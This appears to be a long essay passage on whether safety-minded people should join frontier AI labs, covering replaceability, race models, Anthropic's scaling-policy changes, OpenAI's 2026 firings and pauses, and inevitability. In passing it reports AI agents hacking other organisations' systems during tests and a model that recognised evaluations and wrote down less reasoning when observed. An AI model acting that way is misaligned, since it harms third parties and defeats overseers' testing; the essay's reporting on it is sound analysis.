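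The commenter answered that a capabilities engineer can have influence by speaking up. They may see developments that the lab hides from its safety staff, and colleagues find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than someone whose job is to worry about safety. That is plausible, but 80,000 Hours advises people who want to change a company from inside to spend almost all of their working time doing their job well, because criticism carries more weight from a high performer. For a capabilities engineer, that means excelling at the work they think is dangerous. Its review also treats influence over a company's culture as a bonus, and recommends avoiding capabilities and commercial roles unless the applicant trusts the leadership enough to "feel awesome" about helping the company.

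Safety researchers often have more discretion, since they may choose what to study and how to interpret the results. The review describes such roles as very hard to fill, because they need skill, sometimes years of experience, and a detailed understanding of the risks. The best argument for taking a safety job is that the post might otherwise stay empty or go to someone who would do the work much less well. As with Sophie's job at the charity, refusing would then mean losing a lot, even if the runner-up were just as careful.

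In a few other jobs, carelessness could do a lot of damage. These include deciding what outside auditors may see, writing the rules for releasing a model, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves. A lab might fill these jobs with competent people who see them as ordinary corporate work. The claim that a replacement would be less careful is strongest here. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is useful however responsible the company is, but that the same isn't true of working in its communications department.

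### The case for joining

Researchers inside a lab can use stronger models, more computing power and more information than they could outside. 80,000 Hours thinks this often makes their safety work better. People who write a lab's safety rules also work alongside the people who have to follow them.

Carlsmith, who moved to Anthropic in November 2025, has published one of the fullest accounts of such a choice. He thinks his background suits him to help write the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and that the document's contents will matter more as models surpass human abilities. He also wants to see firsthand the problems he had written about. He raises the objection that most of the risk comes from AI models that disobey such a document, so improving its wording may not help much. He answers that obedient models could also cause a catastrophe, and that the document's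 contents may affect how reliably models obey it.

His case rests on what he can contribute, not on a claim that a less careful person would otherwise have the job. He admits that, as a first approximation, new employees should expect to strengthen whatever their employer is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm. But he thinks particular jobs can be exceptions, and gives Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who work on safety at Anthropic, as examples of people who are right to be there. He tentatively believes that Anthropic does more good than harm, partly because he feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it. He notes, though, that this comparison has to include what its staff would be doing instead.

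Carlsmith also thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that this technology destroys humanity's future, and that Anthropic might be the company that does it. He argues that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the risk, and that the only viable justifications for trying to build it "appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop it anyways instead". He rejects this argument when people add that they want to be part of the action. So he uses what others would do to defend building superintelligence at all, rather than to defend his own job.

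One reader replied that the essay reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and thought Carlsmith could achieve more by campaigning for an international treaty. Carlsmith supports such restraints, but he doubts that outsiders are always better placed to bring them about, because a lab can share evidence of danger and back regulation with unusual credibility. He is wary of counting on Anthropic to do either if it would cripple its business, which is when restraint would matter most.

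Defenders of joining also worry about what happens to a lab that careful people avoid. The commenter on Ellen's essay argued that colleagues' beliefs tend to converge, so a lab where somebody keeps explaining that the technology could kill everyone will take the danger more seriously. In a lab with 100 careful people out of 1,000, one refusal cuts the careful share only from 10% to 9.9%. If all 100 left, the share would fall to zero, but the lab would also lose any of their work that it couldn't replace. The commenter assumed that others would do that work about as well, which is much less plausible if 100 people leave at once.

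If careful people do the most good where they are rarest, this worry also implies that they should join the least careful lab. Carlsmith chose Anthropic partly because he trusts its attitude to safety more than its competitors'. He acknowledges that it may already employ too many of the people who worry about AI risk, which could encourage groupthink and make them reluctant to criticise it, and that he is adding to the problem. He joined anyway because he thinks this particular job is better done there. He may well be right, but his replacement is least likely to be reckless at a lab that already has many people like him.

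The experts 80,000 Hours has consulted disagree. It based its review on three surveys of people it regards as knowledgeable, and published the answers to one of them in *Anonymous advice*, where 11 anonymous experts consider whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take capabilities jobs. One begins by saying that nobody has a plan to prevent advanced AI from destroying the world. Another sees many considerations of similar weight on both sides. The answers of 11 hand-picked people can show that informed opinion is divided, but they can't establish which side is right. In 2024, 80,000 Hours revised the review because the events of the previous year had made it more concerned about working at these companies, though it still recommends some roles there.

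### Safety work that speeds up products

Safety work can also make AI more capable, or at least more profitable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kind of answers that people rate highly. Researchers widely regard this as an alignment technique, and it does make models easier to control. It also made them much more useful to customers, and 80,000 Hours accepts that it arguably sped up the field.

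Ellen thinks the problem is general. Tools for inspecting and steering a model help engineers build products, and research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for new ones. A visible safety team helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers and reassure politicians. Managers can also move safety staff to other work when competition increases, and those who object can comply or lose their jobs.

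80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, though it admits that people strongly disagree about which research has done so. Carlsmith thinks some people in AI safety have been too cautious about possibly speeding up capabilities. Neither estimates how much safety research speeds them up.

### Weighing a speed-up against a safety gain

In an online debate about whether engineers should work at frontier labs, a defender of joining supposed that the labs have a 20% chance of building a safely aligned superintelligence, and said that raising it to 20.01% would be an incredible accomplishment for one person. A critic accepted the 20% for the sake of argument, but added that alignment researchers at nonprofits might have an 80% chance of solving the problem given enough time. Joining a lab could raise the labs' chance by 0.01 percentage points but also bring superintelligence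 closer, leaving the nonprofits less time. According to the critic, joining does net harm if it cuts the nonprofits' chance by as little as 0.0025 points.

The critic gave no derivation, but the figure is correct if success by either group is enough and the groups succeed or fail independently. The labs' extra 0.01 points matter only in the 20% of cases where the nonprofits fail, so they add 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002 points, to the overall chance of success. A loss of x points for the nonprofits matters only in the 80% of cases where the labs fail, so it lowers that chance by 0.8x points. These changes cancel out when x is 0.0025.

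More generally, let a be the labs' chance of success, b the nonprofits' chance, and g the gain that the new researcher brings to the labs. Also let u be the chance that the labs would use a solution somebody else had found, which the critic took to be certain. Then:

break-even loss = g × (1 − u × b) / (u × (1 − a))

The table keeps g at 0.01 points and changes the other inputs.

| Labs' chance (a) | Nonprofits' chance (b) | Chance that labs use the nonprofits' solution (u) | Loss to nonprofits at which joining breaks even |
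|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 100% | 0.0025 points |
| 1% | 80% | 100% | 0.0020 points |
| 20% | 20% | 100% | 0.0100 points |
| 20% | 80% | 50% | 0.0150 points |

The two sides argued at length about the labs' chance of success, but cutting it from 20% to 1% barely changes the result if g stays the same. The nonprofits' chance matters more. The defender thought that alignment would come from ordinary work on large models and that hands-off theoretical approaches were almost certain to fail. If so, a lab employee who leaves the nonprofits with less time does little harm. The chance that labs use an outside solution matters most in this table. Some people thought labs needed alignment researchers on staff to implement one, while the critic's side thought capabilities engineers could follow a good enough manual.

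Nobody in the debate had figures for how much one person's joining lowers the nonprofits' chance. Suppose each month lost lowers it by one point. On the critic's figures, joining then breaks even if the new researcher brings superintelligence forward by a little under two hours. Somebody who supplied a thousandth of the field's progress for a year would bring it forward by about nine hours. A safety researcher whose work sped up the field that much would do net harm, even after achieving the 0.01-point gain. If the speedup were a tenth as large, joining would do net good.

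The answer is also very sensitive to g, and the defender's value of 0.01 points was a guess. At 0.001 points, every figure in the last column of the table falls tenfold. If the lab would otherwise have hired an equally good researcher, the speed-up and the safety gain shrink in the same proportion, so replaceability can't turn a harmful job into a good one. It could if the replacement would be less careful, producing the same speed-up but a smaller safety gain.

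80,000 Hours raises a possibility that would weaken the critic's case, which treats all months as equally valuable. If labs develop powerful AI later, they may have far more computing power by then, so the final stage could go faster and leave less time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones. Speeding up the labs by a month now might then set the nonprofits back by less than a month, or even help them.

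### What the job does to people

Even a careful person in a well-chosen role may change. Some people 80,000 Hours interviewed warned against lab jobs for this reason, expecting new staff to be swayed by the people around them rather than by good arguments. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal of views is unlikely, since leading labs take the risks at least somewhat seriously. But it notes that a lab's employees are a selected group who tend to believe in its decisions, and that some staff stay longer than they think they should because of the pay. It has also heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try out for other roles.

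Carlsmith expected these pressures, and agreed before he started that he could publish most of his writing without Anthropic's approval. In the comments on his essay, a reader asked why he would accept shares in the company when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. He acknowledged the conflict of interest, and said that deciding in favour of safety could cost employees who held shares a lot of money. He planned to accept the shares anyway, at least for now, because the money would give him security and let him donate more.

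An Anthropic employee said in the discussion that owning shares hardly affected their judgement, and that friends at work, a stable high-status job and a reluctance to hurt people's feelings influenced them much more. Another commenter pointed out that people don't notice everything that sways them, and the employee conceded that outsiders had good reason to be sceptical. One Anthropic employee said that the company matches donations of shares, at three to one for some early staff. This gives even staff who plan to donate their money a reason to want the share price to rise.

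All of this is advice and self-report. Measuring how much lab work changes people would require recording new employees' views before they started and comparing them with similar people who went elsewhere. Public statements do show that some lab staff keep their fears. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes a post of 10 September 2026 by Mikita Balesni, then at OpenAI, who thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. A day later his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he could say so. People who have stopped worrying are less likely to announce it, so such posts can't show how common drift is. Someone can also keep the same beliefs but object less often.

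### Insiders at OpenAI

OpenAI's several public conflicts with its safety staff are the best evidence on whether careful people inside a lab can influence it. In 2021, seven employees left to found Anthropic, partly because of disagreements over safety. OpenAI later set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control superintelligence, and publicly promised it 20% of the company's computing power.

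In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers who had worked on that team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. The following month Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike left. Leike said that the company's culture had become increasingly hostile to safety and that the team had been starved of resources, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI: Exodus*. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

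Leike's experience at OpenAI counts heavily against the idea that a careful recruit can steer a lab. OpenAI had made his team a public promise, but he says the team still couldn't get the computing power it needed. His account is one side of a dispute, though OpenAI's decision to close the team supports it. A less careful person in his place might have achieved even less, but anyone in the post could do less good than it had seemed from outside.

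The 2026 dismissals are harder to interpret. Around 1 October, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated how the company's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and he had argued inside the company that METR needed more access. Balesni was reportedly trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read, and had discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive.

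The Journal reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Its security staff examined their phones and found that some had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote: "Talking to METR was my job." Wang says the company told her it was firing her for opening an executive's email, although an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not a problem.

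OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that their investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in an open letter about their dismissal, but did not say what it was. They also insisted that the company has never fired anyone for raising concerns. Their full statement appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

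Nobody outside the company can tell whether the firings were justified, but critics mostly side with the researchers. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests. thezvi concedes that OpenAI could have good reasons it can't legally or ethically make public, but thinks the company's record justifies suspicion and expects its remaining staff to speak less freely. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups.

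Either way, the dismissals count against the assumption that careful people stay in their jobs. If the researchers are right, a lab can remove staff who push too hard. If OpenAI is right, people doing legitimate safety work with outsiders can still break its secrecy rules and lose their jobs. Neither account suggests that the researchers had no influence while they were there. METR's report revealed how many of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack, and Jacob Coxon described it as a turning point for him shortly before he resigned from Anthropic. A less determined contact might have asked for less access on METR's behalf, though METR might have learned much the same anyway.

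Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, is more optimistic about dissent. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he argues that objections from staff, together with pressure from journalists and campaigners, have achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved. He attributes this partly to the companies' fear of losing people they need. If he is right, the staff with the most influence are those a lab would struggle to replace, and their refusal to work there would also hurt it most.

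In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations, including METR, assess its models from inside the company. The three researchers' letter had asked it to keep its promise to do so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman pledged in September, before the dismissals. Because the pledge came before the letter, it's hard to say whether the letter made any difference.

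## If one company stopped, would a less careful one take its place?

Some engineers join a frontier lab because they think it is more careful than its rivals and want it to stay near the front. They make no claim about whether someone else would take the job if they didn't, so their case for joining is only as good as the company's case for existing.

### Anthropic's case for building what it fears

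Anthropic has published the fullest version of the argument that a less careful developer would take its place. In the constitution it released for Claude in January 2026, the company describes its decision to build a technology it considers very dangerous as a calculated bet. If powerful AI is coming regardless, it would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave the frontier to others who care less about safety.

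Dario Amodei adds a second way Anthropic might do good, which he calls the race to the top. As thezvi explains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them. As evidence, Amodei says many candidates join because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

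thezvi likes this tactic but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to seem a good cultural fit. Amodei is also the only witness to how well it works. If he is right, the same channel is open to people who refuse to work at any lab, since they too can tell the companies why.

The two mechanisms require different things of Anthropic. thezvi points out that a lab can set a good example from second place, and that Amodei admits this. That is hard to reconcile with the claim by Anthropic's head of public policy that nobody can do safety from second place. An engineer who joins to make Claude more capable is relying on the benefits of Anthropic being ahead, which may be small if its progress makes competitors hurry.

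### Another lab means another competitor

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman use a mathematical model to study how teams racing to build the first powerful AI affect one another's caution. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is not safe, everyone suffers a disaster.

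A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's skill, and the best team is ahead of the second by a gap of g. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − g. Winning that way is worth about s − g to it, while staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s. So it stays behind as long as:

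s − g ≤ (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ g / e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of g / e, capped at 1. With a gap (g) of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With e = 0.5, the chance falls to 60%. With e = 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

Extra competitors shrink the gap between the best two teams. If each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, that gap averages 1/3 with two teams, 1/4 with three and 1/6 with five. With complete enmity, the chance of disaster is therefore 67%, 75% and 83%. Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks counts for more than skill. They also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's abilities. AI companies publish benchmark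 scores every few weeks, which gives their rivals some of this information.

This counts against founding another lab, even a well-meaning one. Suppose two labs have skills of 0.9 and 0.5, with complete enmity between them. The leader can keep a safety level of 0.4 and stay ahead. If a third lab enters with a skill of 0.8, that level falls to 0.1. If the newcomer instead enters at 0.95 and takes the lead, it can keep a level of only 0.05, however responsible its founders are. A newcomer makes this race safer only if its lead is bigger than the previous leader's was. Anthropic has instead ended up roughly level with OpenAI.

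Anthropic's defenders can fairly object that the model leaves out most of the good the company claims to do. In the model, safety slows every team equally, and no team's research reduces that slowdown for the others. If Anthropic's research or example did reduce it, rivals could be safer without losing speed. That benefit would have to outweigh the effect of a narrower gap, and nobody has measured either.

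Enmity may also be a bigger problem than the number of labs. Samuel Marks said that developers fear their rivals would abuse AI or build it less safely. Only the fear of abuse counts as enmity in the model, because it is a reason to object to a rival winning even if the rival builds AI safely. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) argues that the labs race because they are afraid of one another, and that each chief executive thinks he is "the safe pair of hands". If so, the belief that justifies each lab's existence also makes it harder for all of them to be careful without falling behind.

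In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI first. It described a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the model, that would remove a team and widen the leader's lead. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned, and a company that considers itself the safest will rarely judge that a rival qualifies.

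Some experimental evidence suggests that being behind makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but each player who chose it accumulated risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers concluded that unsafe choices came not only from people's attitudes to risk but also from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. The participants endangered only themselves, though, so the experiment can't show how people race when the loss would fall on everyone.

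### When the least cautious decides

A group can also go wrong without any rivalry. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes several actors who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can do something that affects them all. Each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether it is a good idea. Because it takes only one of them to act, it will happen if the most optimistic actor thinks it is a good idea, even if the others disagree.

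Suppose five companies could each release a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it is safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty companies it is 88%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Very few of those programmes could train a frontier model, so the relevant number is much closer to five. The companies also hire from the same pool and read the same papers, so their mistakes are not independent, which lowers the 41%.

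If one of the five companies gives up the technology, the chance that at least one company makes the mistake falls from 41% to 34%. But if the company that stops was unusually careful, with only a 2% chance of making the mistake, the overall chance falls only from 36% to 34%. Stopping therefore reduces the risk less when the company is more careful, which is the best support in either model for the view that a responsible company achieves little by stopping.

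But it is poor support for going ahead. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that actors in this position give weight to what the others think, for instance by acting only if most of the group would. An actor more willing than its peers has reason to suspect that it is the one making the mistake. This advice applies to a lab that believes it can safely build what others can't.

### A promise to pause, with a lead

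Anthropic once pledged to pause regardless of what its competitors did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

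Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer study how to make AI safe. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

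The new policy has three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
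| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A "highly capable" model here is one that could dramatically speed up AI research. In February, Anthropic's working test was whether the model could produce two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

None of the commitments to delay covers a close race with a careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic and its employees describe when they explain why the company must compete. The leader in Armstrong's model behaves similarly, since it is only as cautious as its lead allows. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and the policy doesn't say how many months count as significant. If Anthropic had a six-month lead and considered anything under four months insignificant, it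 could delay for only two months before the commitment lapsed.

Anthropic softened this slightly in April by adding that it might also pause in other cases, though it called the April changes mostly clarifications. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. A defender could say the new policy is more honest, because a company under enough pressure would probably have broken the old promise anyway. Even so, anyone who joined Anthropic because it had promised to stop now works for a company that promises much less.

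OpenAI has a similar escape clause. It said in 2025 that it might loosen its safety rules if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*). So a single careless company could give OpenAI a reason to lower its standards. That company would also cancel Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors, which applies only if all of them are careful.

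### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed some training in the summer of 2026, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

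Competitors kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, according to 9to5Mac and Bloomberg. Companies prepare such releases for months, so the dates can't show whether any competitor sped up because OpenAI had slowed down.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost much by pausing for a few weeks. It began rolling out its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Four days later, Artificial Analysis ranked it joint first with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on an index that combines several benchmarks. Rodriguez argues that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and best researchers. That may well be true of a long pause, but any losses from this one were too small to see from outside.

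The pause also improved safety less than it might have. Rodriguez reports that outside testers found Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it recognized that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

In late September, after another incident, OpenAI said it would pause training that lets its most capable models use tools until it had better safeguards, according to the Associated Press. The Jerusalem Post reported that the company had also held back a model more powerful than Astra, although both OpenAI and Anthropic had launched new models that month to win customers. Google announced its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, with restricted access. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had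 delayed a model because of safety and security concerns.

There is no visible case of a less careful company taking the place of one that paused, and at least one rival delayed a model of its own. But these pauses were all short or covered only part of a company's work, so they are a weak test of what would happen if a leading lab stopped for a year.

### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

In February 2026 a rival replaced Anthropic as a supplier to the US Defense Department. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks.

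People who think refusal is futile can cite how quickly Anthropic was replaced, but it is harder to say whether the replacement was less careful. Sam Altman said OpenAI's agreement contained the same two limits. Critics doubted that its wording would enforce them, and within days OpenAI amended it to strengthen the language on surveillance. If Anthropic hadn't refused in public, few people would have read OpenAI's contract so closely. Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of classified military work, but it probably affected the next supplier's terms.

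A contract is also much easier for another company to take over than a place at the frontier. OpenAI already had a comparable model and only needed to agree terms. Google had likewise known that other suppliers existed when it walked away from Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage.

### How much time a stop would buy

Suppose the leading company would reach a dangerous level of capability in 12 months, and the next company is three months behind but moving at the same speed. If the leader stops for good, the second company gets there in 15 months. Stopping delays the danger by three months, the size of the gap, and the delay would be the same if the danger were two years away.

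The two leading companies in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, were level on Artificial Analysis's index on 7 September, and two weeks later Anthropic released a model that scored five points higher. If either had stopped then, the other would have reached the next level at about the same time anyway, or at most a few weeks later.

If both stopped, the delay would last until a third company caught up. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks the others will find it hard to catch up, but he gives no figure in months. If every American company stopped, the delay would depend on how far behind China was. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

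Amodei hopes for more time than that. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. On these figures, no company could gain that much time alone, and neither could all the American companies together unless the gap with China widened. This is one reason he backs tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks it is.

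These estimates are rough. They compare released models, and a company may have a much stronger one that it hasn't released. They also assume that followers would move at the same speed whatever the leader did. But followers copy the leader's published methods, and some train their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. If the leader stopped releasing models, followers would slow down, so the delay would be longer than the gap between them. The delay would be shorter if the leader's customers and researchers moved to the followers.

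### Pacing together or stopping alone

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He did not propose a halt. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, in 2023 he saw little sense in slowing down, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them, but he now thought the situation "totally different".

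Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. The other two depend on other people because, according to the July letter on pacing AI, which he signed, every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down (quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, so his concern is not limited to American rivals.

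Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, thinks the companies could stop on their own. He told Reuters that their version of pacing the frontier is "don't speed up a lot", and that anyone doing something very dangerous should just slow down. The Los Angeles Times acknowledges in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that the leading companies could, in theory, slow down at any time. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, wonders what the practical difficulty is when some of the people supposedly trapped in the race themselves say that it is a huge and imminent danger.

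The two sides disagree about what kind of problem this is. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the industry's view. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If the labs are in one, only an agreement between them can help.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that people overestimate what the winner would gain, that racing adds to risks the racer also bears, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If so, slowing down may be in a company's own interest. This is easiest to believe for someone who, like Irving, thinks the chance of human extinction is about 50%, because winning is worth little to a company that may not survive it.

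Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause suggest that coordination isn't the only obstacle to one. thezvi reports that he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has potential benefits, and because he believes it can be built safely. The last two reasons would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors.

One practical advantage of stopping alone is that it is plainly legal. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products looks like a restriction on output, which American courts ordinarily treat as illegal in itself. Altman has said that OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

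Critics also suspect the motives behind a joint slowdown. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the rules Amodei wants would burden new companies and protect incumbents such as Anthropic. Even if that is true, the rules could still reduce the danger, because in Armstrong's model keeping newcomers out of the race tends to make it safer.

How much one lab achieves by stopping depends on how the other labs respond. Suppose five labs each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 41%. If one stops and the others don't change, the total falls to 34%. Stopping reduces the total risk unless it makes the other four so much more reckless that each one's risk rises above about 12.3%. If the lab that stops had a risk of only 2%, an increase from 10% to about 10.5% in each of the others would cancel the benefit.

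On these invented figures, Irving's advice is good for an average lab and doubtful for a much safer one. The leading labs would probably all consider themselves much safer than average, and most of them would have to be wrong.

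## Is advanced AI bound to be built?

Stopping achieves little if the technology is coming whatever anybody does, and some of the people who run the labs think it is. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", and arguably ever since people learned to control fire. Bell Labs built the first transistor in 1947, and 78 years passed without anybody building powerful AI, so his claim is compatible with superintelligence arriving in 2028 or in 2060. Yet he makes it in a paragraph about why nobody can stop the technology or even slow it substantially.

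### Possible, eventual, soon, or like this

People who call advanced AI inevitable may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | Main support for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible in principle | Human brains are physical systems that do intellectual work | Whether anybody ever builds it |
| Somebody will build it eventually | The history of invention, and its enormous value | When, by whom and how carefully |
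| Somebody will build it soon | Recent progress and investment | Whether companies or governments could slow it down, and who builds it |
| Today's leading companies will build it soon, with their current methods | Their lead in money, chips and staff | Very little |

Each claim implies the one above it but not the one below. It is hard to doubt that superintelligence is possible. A brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, and there is no obvious reason it should be the best thinking machine physics allows. The first two claims leave open when and how superintelligence would be built, and an engineer's choice can affect both.

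The slide from weak claims to strong ones also happens outside the labs. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) answers critics who had listed "it is inevitable" among researchers' reasons for building machines that make moral decisions. Two of the co-authors, Susan and Michael Anderson, replied that they had made a weaker claim, that people would inevitably build autonomous machines whose actions matter morally, and that somebody would therefore have to study machine ethics. They still wanted to keep humans in charge of some decisions.

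Even if somebody is certain to build superintelligence, a short delay can be very valuable. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing human extinction if it arrives now, and each extra year of safety research cuts that chance by a fifth. A two-year delay then lowers it to 12.8%. These numbers are invented, but Amodei (2026) likewise says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

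Delay would also postpone any cures that AI brings. Amodei hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose superintelligence would end all deaths on the day it arrived. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would then be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. In the example, the first year of delay lowers it by four points. Someone who thinks the labs would waste the extra time, or that the danger is very small, should conclude that the delay isn't worth it.

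### Discoveries that several people make at once

The classic evidence for inevitability comes from discoveries that several people made independently. "Are Inventions Inevitable?", a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 of these, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that once a culture has the necessary ingredients, somebody will put them together. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 cases he and Elinor Barber had studied. Of these, 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three, and a few involved as many as nine. He thought that even when only one person made a discovery, somebody else was usually about to make it.

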